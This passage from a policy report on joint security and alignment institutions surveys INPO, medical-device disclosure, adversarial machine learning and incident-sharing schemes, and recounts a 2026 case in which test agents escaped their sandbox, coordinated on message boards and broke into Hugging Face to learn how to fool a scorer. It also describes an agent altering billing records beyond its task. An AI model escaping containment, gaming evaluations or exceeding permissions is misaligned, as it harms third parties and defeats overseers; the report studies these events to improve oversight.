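Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that, of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture was strong. If newcomers stay out of INPO and the NRC cuts inspections, the least experienced companies could get less scrutiny from both.

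INPO also did not close the gap between safety and security. The areas it lists for full reviews include fire protection and emergency preparedness, but not physical security.

The oil industry had a chance to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling urged the industry to transform its safety culture. Petroleum News reported that the commission recommended a body like INPO but warned that the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear industry and that self-regulation had a "checkered history". INPO then dealt with only 26 utilities, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

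In 2011 the oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had warned about that group's double role. INPO avoids promoting nuclear power because that could damage its credibility. A peer-review body for AI would have the same reason to stay separate from AI companies' lobbying.

### Medical devices

Hackers and the makers of medical devices began as opponents. In 2008 a team that included the computer scientist Kevin Fu and the cardiologist William Maisel showed that someone with radio equipment close to a patient could read data from an implanted defibrillator and change its settings. The team also recognised that access controls strong enough to keep attackers out could delay an emergency doctor treating an unconscious patient.

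Manufacturers often saw such research as an attack on their reputation. In 2016 the security company MedSec gave them good reason to when it took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet that St. Jude's shares would fall. St. Jude sued both. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed flaws in the home transmitter that communicates with the implants. That August it announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

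Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer estimated that this one would make about 0.003% of the pacemakers stop working completely, or roughly 14 if every patient received it. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient. Patients had to weigh a small medical risk against an uncertain risk of attack, so they needed advice from both cardiologists and security researchers.

In December 2016 the FDA added to its 2014 guidance by offering manufacturers an incentive to cooperate. They could skip certain formal reports about a flaw if it had not seriously harmed anyone, and if they told customers about it within 30 days, fixed it within 60, and belonged to an organisation for sharing security information. The agency later encouraged manufacturers to bring devices to the DEF CON hacker conference, where researchers could test them alongside the companies' engineers.

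In 2022, Congress then made cooperation a legal duty. Companies seeking to sell a new internet-connected device must give the FDA a plan for handling reported flaws, including coordinated disclosure, and a list of the device's software. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. Maisel and Fu both worked at the agency, at different times, so it had people with experience in both fields.

These rules changed what companies do, but it is hard to show that they protected patients. There was no well-documented case of a hacker harming someone through an implant before the rules, so the lack of one since then is weak evidence that the rules worked. The law also does little for the older equipment that hospitals already own.

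AI developers are in a similar position when outsiders report flaws, and retraining a model to fix one problem can create another. But no US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so an AI regulator would lack the FDA's strongest means of getting a reluctant company to cooperate.

### Two fields that began with a few results

Usable security and security economics did not need a new law or a large budget. Usable security studies why people struggle with secure software, which takes knowledge of both security and human behaviour. Two 1999 studies made the problem hard to ignore. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message using PGP, a well-known encryption program. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse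 found that employees often broke password rules because the rules didn't fit their work and nobody had explained the threats.

Security researchers could not easily dismiss these results, and others could repeat the experiments cheaply. In 2005 the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) gave the new field a regular place to meet and publish. Before that, a researcher whose paper combined security and usability had to persuade reviewers from one field or the other that it belonged there.

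Practice changed slowly. In 2017, 18 years after Adams and Sasse published their study, the US standards agency NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords at regular intervals. Encrypted email improved even less. In a 2015 test of a newer program, only one of ten pairs exchanged messages securely. Messaging apps got further by encrypting everything automatically, which removed the task that people had kept failing.

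Security economics began with a puzzle about cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks usually had to refund the money unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually blame the customer, yet according to the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson argued that their staff had become careless because complaints cost the banks so little, a cause that a purely technical review of the machines would not have revealed.

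Anderson set out the general argument in a 2001 paper, and the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) first met in Berkeley the next year. The workshop let economists and security researchers argue about the same data. In 2004, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding software flaws does much good if the supply is practically endless. A year later, Andy Ozment replied with records from the OpenBSD operating system suggesting that its supply of flaws was shrinking. The debate is relevant again because AI models are generating thousands of flaw reports.

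Security and alignment researchers could start just as cheaply by producing a result that neither group could get alone. The ROME engineers nearly did this when they matched firewall records with training logs. But if findings take 18 years to change official advice, the models they describe will be out of use long before then. A workshop on AI agents would therefore need to include AI companies that have agreed in advance to test its recommendations.

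### A decade of failed defences

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, produced many papers and drew researchers from both security and machine learning, but it made little progress on its best-known problem. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, offered this history as a warning to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

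A tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. In Carlini's example, a model labels a picture as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After changes that a person would hardly notice, it labels the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence.

Testing a defence should have been easy, because the attack uses the same mathematics as training. Let L be the model's error on an image x with the correct label y, and let θ be the model's weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the error:

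minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y)

An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that increases it:

maximise over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y)

Ordinary software has no such shortcut, so people have to hunt for most bugs one at a time. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and usually it didn't. In one defence published at a leading security conference, the classifier was right about 92% of ordinary images. The attack used to test it in the paper raised its accuracy instead of lowering it, and the paper offered an explanation. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

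The field didn't have a good common test until 2020, when researchers introduced a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack then levelled off, short of the roughly 90% that earlier progress had suggested it would reach by around 2024. By that time, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

Carlini's main advice is to choose a problem that doesn't require solving this one first. Guaranteeing that a model will refuse every harmful request, however it is worded, would probably require solving it. AI control partly fits the advice, because some of its methods, such as limiting which servers an agent can reach, don't depend on how the model reads a sentence. But other control methods use one model to watch another, and the watching model can have the same weakness.

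Carlini also expects alignment researchers to have more trouble checking their work. An image has a correct label, but nobody has a formula that recognises every set of bomb-making instructions. Text gives an attacker fewer possible inputs than images do. When asked, Carlini accepted that this might make defence easier, but said nobody knew how to tell whether a defence for a language model worked. Carlini worried that people would try their best to break each defence and learn little when they failed. AI models can now do original security research, so they may be better testers, but a model's failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe either.

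In the talk, Carlini says that if an adversary can't make a model fail, the model won't fail by chance, so adversarial testing also covers accidents. This holds for an adversary who would find any weakness that exists, but a real red team can miss one, and a misaligned model that is more capable than the team might find it.

Carlini suspects the field may have made its problem too hard by assuming an attacker who has full access to the model and can alter any pixel. Defenders of a nuclear plant plan for an attacker of specified strength, which gives them a target they can meet. Researchers' incentives may have made things worse. Zhang counted more papers on attacks than on defences at security venues, and a defence could evidently reach a top conference before anyone had attacked it properly. A joint venue for security and alignment could require authors to have an independent team test each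 new safeguard before publication.

### What each form needs

People mostly write about institutions that succeeded, which makes it hard to learn why they worked. Suppose 8 of 10 successful peer-review bodies had strong support from chief executives, and so did 40 of 50 failed ones. The share is 80% in both groups, so executive support wouldn't help predict success, but someone who studied only the successes might think it did. The oil industry and adversarial machine learning provide some balance, but nobody seems to have properly counted the failures.

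Bodies founded after a disaster also tend to get too much credit. Frightened companies may have become more careful for a few years anyway.

Regulators have been criticized for longer. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of letting serious safety issues drag on because the industry had captured it. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warned that AI companies' demand for electricity was pressuring officials to loosen nuclear safety rules. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes moving away from prescriptive rules on physical security. Flexible rules aren't necessarily weaker, but inspectors need more expertise to judge whether each plant's solution is good enough.

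These forms of institution also depend on each other. The NRC and an insurer back INPO, and security researchers made more progress with device makers once the FDA took their findings seriously. Security and alignment researchers can start a workshop series without anyone's permission, but peer review among AI companies would probably need a regulator first, or at least customers and insurers who insist on it. Other standing bodies include CERT teams and ISACs, which share information about security incidents, and agencies that investigate air accidents.

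| Form | Examples | Conditions it needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing body | The IAEA's advisory groups, WINS | Long-term funding, members from both professions, someone with the power to act on its advice | It repeats the same recommendations for years |
| Peer review among firms | INPO | Few firms, a shared reputation, confidential reports, a regulator and an insurer in the background | Newcomers stay out, and outsiders can't check the reviews |
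| Regulator | The FDA for medical devices, the NRC | Legal power to refuse approval, staff who understand both fields | Industry gains too much influence, or older products escape the rules |
| Workshop series | SOUPS, WEIS | A few surprising results that researchers can repeat cheaply, a place to publish mixed work | Papers accumulate while practice changes slowly |

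## Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities

Security researchers have had a permanent body for sharing warnings since 1988. That November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and it slowed or stopped perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet. A friend of Morris sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to open the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which would collect reports and send trusted advice.

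### How security shares information

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the vendor or to CERT/CC. The centre checks the report, works out whose products contain the flaw, tells those vendors privately and sets a date for publication. In its early years it usually waited for a fix, and some vendors took so long that researchers published flaws in protest. CERT/CC changed its policy in 2000 and now normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a fix.

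Publishing a flaw seems to make vendors patch it sooner, but it also tells attackers about the flaw. In a 2010 study of patch dates, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. They couldn't assign publication dates at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that people publish early.

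ISACs share news of attacks rather than flaws. A presidential directive encouraged them in 1998, and American banks opened the first a year later. A bank that notices an attack can send the ISAC the attacking server's address. The ISAC removes the bank's name and passes the address to its other members, who block it. Members mark each message with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means that only the named recipients may see the message, and green means that the whole community may.

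An ISAC may fail to share a warning widely enough. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) reports that in May 2000, a financial information-sharing body knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices.

### Do the warnings help?

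The best-documented sharing system is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US government uses to pass warnings from computer to computer. Auditors found that it gained participants and carried far more data in 2019 and 2020, but that the information wasn't always good enough to identify or stop a threat, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. By 2024 it was down to 105, 18 of them federal, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes central sharing schemes.

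The volume of data rose in 2024 even though the number of participants fell, but one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection, so most of the data would have been lost if that company had left. The drop in participants probably overstates the loss of reach, since some participants are ISACs that pass warnings on to their own members. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's internal auditor made one recommendation, which was that officials decide whether to keep the system (DHS OIG, 2025).

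ISACs are harder to judge because their exchanges are confidential, and nobody seems to have compared their members with similar firms that don't belong. A coalition of industry groups told Congress that the law behind such sharing had "meaningfully improved" their response to large incidents, but the coalition also wanted Congress to renew the law.

In 2020, a study led by Xander Bouwman compared the warnings that two leading companies sold about the same 22 groups of attackers, and found an average overlap of 4% at most. Each company evidently saw only a small part of the attackers' activity, so pooling warnings could help a lot. In 2022, Bouwman led a study of a volunteer network of more than 4,000 people who shared warnings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the network's material came from sources the industry already had. Existing services already listed 58% of the web addresses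 on its blocklist, but only about 25% of those related to COVID-19. An AI body would probably also add most by focusing on incidents that other channels don't handle.

### Why companies hold back

According to CNAS, a US company that reported a weakness before 2015 risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust regulators or being sued by its shareholders. The Internet Governance Project calls the antitrust risk a myth, because the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law have long said that proper sharing of technical threat data is legal. But private parties can also bring antitrust suits, and shareholders can sue on other grounds.

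Companies have some reason to fear for their reputations. A 2003 study of US share prices by Katherine Campbell and colleagues found a significant fall after breaches of confidential data, but none after other breaches. An AI company might expect a larger fall if its own agent attacked somebody.

Companies would still have a reason to free ride even if their lawyers and investors didn't object to sharing incidents. Suppose there are five AI companies, each has one incident a year, and a report costs $200,000 in staff time and legal advice but saves each of the other four $100,000. If every company reports, each pays $200,000 and gains $400,000. A company that stays silent while the others report pays nothing and still gains $400,000. Each company is better off staying silent whatever the others do, but if all five stay silent, none of them gains anything.

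Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn described this problem in a 2003 model of how companies share security information. An ISAC can reduce it by giving full reports only to members who contribute, though it can't easily distinguish a company that hides its incidents from one that has none. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in 2005. In their model, sharing is worth more in industries where products are close substitutes, as AI models are to a fair degree. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its prediction on real ISACs.

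### What does not carry over to AI models

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix is possible and that a deadline will get the developer to make it. A misaligned behaviour may have no fix. The developer can retrain the model, but the behaviour may return in a slightly different situation. A 45-day deadline would still push the developer to act, for example by removing a permission or adding monitoring, but these measures would not remove the underlying tendency.

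The same weakness may also affect several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues constructed text that made openly available models ignore their safety training, and some of it also worked on commercial models from other developers. Security's nearest equivalent is a flaw in a design that many vendors use, such as the Spectre flaws in processors. Researchers told processor makers about Spectre in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The news broke six days early, after outsiders noticed odd changes to Linux and worked out roughly what they were for. It is hard for a dozen companies to keep a secret for seven months, and they might have to keep a model behaviour secret for longer if it has no patch.

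A description of an AI incident or vulnerability can help someone misuse a model. Descriptions of software flaws also help attackers, but they lose most of their value once users install the fix. An account of how an agent avoided its monitoring could stay useful to attackers through several generations of models. Developers also train new models on public text, so a detailed public report might end up in the next agent's training data.

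The trade-off between openness and secrecy can be written as a rough rule. Let n be the number of organisations that a report would help, r the reduction in each one's chance of suffering the same incident, and L the loss from one incident. Let q be the chance that the description reaches somebody who would misuse it, and M the harm that person could do. Sharing is worthwhile if

n × r × L > q × M

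Suppose a report would cut the risk of an incident at each of four other AI developers from 30% to 10%. Each incident would cost $5 million, and misuse of the report would cost $20 million. The expected benefit is $4 million, so publishing would do more harm than good because it makes misuse nearly certain. Telling only the four developers, with a 5% chance of a leak, has an expected cost of $1 million and is clearly worth it. But if 40 companies run similar agents and each would benefit as much, the expected benefit is $40 million and publishing is the better choice. The cost of misuse stays the same if there is no fix, but for ordinary software it falls as users install one, which is the main reason for publishing eventually.

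All these numbers are invented, and M is the hardest to estimate. Alignment researchers can judge whether a described behaviour would be easy to provoke, and security researchers can judge what an attacker would gain from it.

### Designing a reporting scheme

The organisers first have to decide what counts as reportable. Gekker and colleagues would include near misses and defensive lessons as well as incidents, vulnerabilities and threats. People can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, and near misses happen more often. The definition should cover any action an agent takes outside its permissions, in testing or in use, whether or not it causes harm. It shouldn't depend on the agent's intentions, which may stay unknown. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines reportable incidents much more narrowly. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens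 outside a test, undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company can easily conclude that it needn't report.

A broad definition of an incident can produce too many reports. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and one in 100,000 exceeds the agent's permissions, the company would have to file 100 reports a day. It could instead send monthly totals for minor cases and full reports only for serious or unfamiliar ones.

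Researchers should report an incident or vulnerability first to the owner of any affected system, then to the model's developer, then to others who run the same model. A neutral body is a safer way to inform the wider group than direct contact between competitors, but it needs analysts from both security and alignment. Gekker and colleagues point out that a few AI companies hold much of the important knowledge.

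The body that receives a report should remove customers' data, the reporter's name where possible, and any step that would let a reader repeat the behaviour before passing it on. This is easier with security records than with AI logs. An attacker's server address is about as useful without the victim's name, but an alignment researcher may not be able to tell from a summary of an agent's log why the agent acted as it did. Analysts could instead read the full log on the developer's premises and circulate only their findings.

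Speed conflicts with accuracy, so it is better to report an incident twice. The first report could give the bare facts within a day or so, and the second could explain them some weeks later. A 2022 US law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that would put this into effect is still under review. AI companies have been much slower. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they often disclosed this year's breakouts by agents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. According to Gekker and colleagues, a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as models change, so a slow warning can be useless.

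Legal protection has to cover the risks that discourage companies from sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 stops the US government from releasing shared threat information under freedom-of-information requests or using it against the company in regulatory proceedings. It also protects the company from lawsuits over sharing information through designated government channels, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, even if OpenAI had shared the details promptly.

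It is also unclear how the 2015 law applies to AI. An agent's unauthorised change to a database probably counts as a cyber threat, but a model lying to a tester without accessing or changing anything it shouldn't probably doesn't. Alignment researchers want reports of that kind of behaviour. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers another kind of protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. A similar rule for AI companies would encourage early reports, but it would have to exclude negligence so that companies couldn't avoid penalties for it just by filing a report.

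Reporters should get something in return, even if it's only a quick answer about whether anyone else has seen the same thing. The lack of this is hurting software disclosure. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), an experienced researcher describes giving up on disclosure programmes after a decade of contributions because the programmes couldn't distinguish good work from AI-written spam. A scheme for agent incidents could give reporters with a record of accuracy faster access to an analyst.

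### One report, two kinds of reader

Suppose a billing software company reports that its coding agent, built on another company's model, went beyond its task.

| Field | Entry | Who needs it most | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent asked to repair a failing test also changed 31 billing records | Both | All members |
| Time and systems | 02:10 to 02:14, one database server | Security | All members |
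| Access used | A key from an earlier task that still worked | Security | All members |
| Containment | Staff withdrew the key at 02:40 and restored the records | Security | All members |
| Outside influence | No sign of an intruder or of planted instructions | Both | All members |
| Model and settings | Developer, version, tools available | Alignment | All members |
| Instructions | "Make the test pass", with no mention of the database | Alignment | Developer and analysts |
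| Full log | Every command, and the model's written reasoning | Alignment | Developer and analysts |
| Repeat runs | The agent tried to change records in 7 of 200 copies of the task | Alignment | All members |
| Unknown | Whether the agent took the records for test data | Both | All members |

If each team read only its own fields, the security team would find a key that still worked after its task had expired, revoke the key and close the case. The alignment team would study the instructions and might never ask why the key still worked.

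The company then repeats the task without the key. The agent tries to change the records in 6 of 200 runs and never succeeds. Security staff would call the problem fixed because the agent can no longer change the records, while alignment researchers would say nothing had changed because it still tries. Both are right, so the form needs separate entries for the access and the behaviour. Next, the company restores the key on a copy of the system and tells the agent to leave the database alone. The agent now tries in 2 of 200 runs. The drop from 7 to 2 could easily be chance, so the company should run more tests before recommending the instruction to others.

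Recipients can also use the repeat rate to decide how many times to run the task. At a rate of 7 in 200, or 3.5%, a company that runs the task 20 times has a 49% chance of missing the behaviour and wrongly concluding that its agent is unaffected. It needs about 85 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Ordinary vulnerability reports rarely need a repeat rate because most software flaws appear every time someone follows the steps to reproduce them.

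### Where things stand in December 2026

No American body yet has the clear job of receiving such a report.

| Arrangement | Purpose | State in early December 2026 | Would it cover the billing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Sharing threats to and from AI | Planned since July 2025 | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinating repairs of software flaws that AI finds | Open since July 2026, voluntary | Only a flaw in the software |
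| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating federal work with AI companies and infrastructure | Discussing reporting standards | Possibly, under future standards |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing among member companies | Agreement announced in March 2025 | If a member chose to share it |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Legal protection for sharing | Expires on 11 December | Probably |

The Trump administration called for the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026, when the plan was still a draft memo, that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had no launch date and didn't want to duplicate private groups' work, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Nobody appears to have announced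 an opening since.

In June, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to set up a clearinghouse that would prevent duplicate scanning for software flaws, check reported flaws and decide which patches matter most. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with help from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything and that, at its launch, officials hadn't explained how they would protect sensitive data. Companies may hesitate to contribute until they know how that data will be protected.

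*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would deal with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Public accounts of the task force don't mention CISA, which has the government's existing relationships with infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that the group could struggle without the agency. On 12 November, the task force's members discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, and ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The incident-reporting standards could matter more for alignment research than Gold Eagle does, because a safety incident doesn't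 have to involve a software flaw.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in their models. This agreement could spread a warning faster than any government scheme. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members use it, and companies like the billing firm aren't members.

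The 2015 information-sharing law has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version includes one, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't support a long renewal without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

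Estimates of the damage from the law's expiry differ widely. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer who expected an expiry to cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article and leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, said in October that there hadn't been "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). These views don't really conflict, because the law was in force for most of that year, and during the gaps companies may have expected Congress to restore it. Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that hadn't yet started sharing, which would include many AI companies.

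Daniel wants Congress to renew the law for a few years while it adds terms for AI, such as capability extraction. Signs of extraction would be fairly easy to share because they are unusual patterns of queries that several companies could recognise, much like ordinary threat data. Experts cited in an auditors' report to Congress in November see uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies don't share information about AI tools.

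### The argument over a central clearinghouse

Critics of Gold Eagle say that the government is duplicating work. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software company Chainguard have all started projects to coordinate flaw reports. Alex Stamos, a security chief at Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that more than a thousand people had left the agency, including many of its AI security experts. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said companies no longer knew whom to send threat intelligence to.

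The clearinghouse may also be too small. It takes in reports through a system that CERT/CC runs. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, says CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also doubts that researchers and software maintainers trust the Treasury. The usual defence of choosing the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws.

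The Internet Governance Project objects to centralisation itself. It expects the clearinghouse to fail as automated sharing did, and prefers giving strong models directly to software maintainers, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. That would help maintainers find flaws, but Glasswing's ledger lists several thousand flaws with no recorded fix, which suggests that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them.

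Supporters answer that somebody has to set priorities. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, argues that organisations can't investigate every flaw and that a central ranking could keep their security teams from facing too many patches at once. Intelligence agencies know which industries hostile states are targeting, and no software company can work that out alone. Some critics accept a limited version. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and told everyone affected would be valuable, and wants officials to record a baseline now so that people can later judge whether it helped. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard says telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for government.

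The hardest objection to answer is that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate projects if one break-in would yield all their secrets. Entries about software flaws become less useful to attackers as people install patches, but a store of agent incidents would grow more dangerous each year because behaviours without a fix would accumulate. An AI-ISAC could reduce this risk by holding only an index of the type of behaviour, the models affected and a person to contact, and leaving the full logs with the companies that produced them.

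## Testing and investigating AI companies together

If AI companies keep the full logs to themselves, outsiders have to visit a company to find out why its agents misbehaved. Three researchers did this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Security and alignment specialists both worked on the case, but mostly separately.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

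According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had used the service to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July.

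By 8 July, agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code, gained administrator access to connected systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

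Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on the company's network, and their investigation found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Both companies had also found the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

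### What the attack logs left open

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's responders used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Before they knew the culprit, they had reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They could also tell that an autonomous system was behind the attack, but not which model it used or what its goal was.

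Hugging Face's first attempt to analyze the attack data failed because commercial models refused to process it. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own servers, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attackers used familiar techniques and that only their speed and autonomy were new. That conclusion is useful to a company defending its servers, but to decide what to change in a model, OpenAI needs to know why the agents attacked.

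OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the test answers. State attorneys general repeated this in an August letter that described an attempt to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models' capabilities and risks, read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different view.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent that submitted its answer would have passed.

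So protecting the answers better would not have removed the main motive. Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI would score them might have removed it, but only because they could then have cheated without leaving the test.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons. The two accounts differ in emphasis, and nobody reconciled them because METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

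A harmful action doesn't prove that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post, points out that researchers who looked closely at earlier cases mostly found benign explanations. In this case, METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. This counts against the simplest benign explanation, that they didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what drives a model, but the attack logs contained no evidence about the agents' motives.

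### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR found that roughly a tenth of all work assignments came from a single agent during the periods when that agent was active. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own scores.

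When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% ever used the board. The rest may have behaved better, or may never have found the board.

Test results help explain who went looking. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI had trained its main research model to be persistent.

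ExploitGym estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, but only 22% had no correct answer. Either the estimate was too high, or models had passed some impossible tasks by cheating. Machine learning staff could have checked this before the tests began, but security staff would have had no reason to.

### What METR could examine

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the public announcement. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

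The return visits led METR to substantially revise its report. OpenAI had selected the first batch of about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the batch did not reliably show what else the agents had been doing. After METR noted the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the main board.

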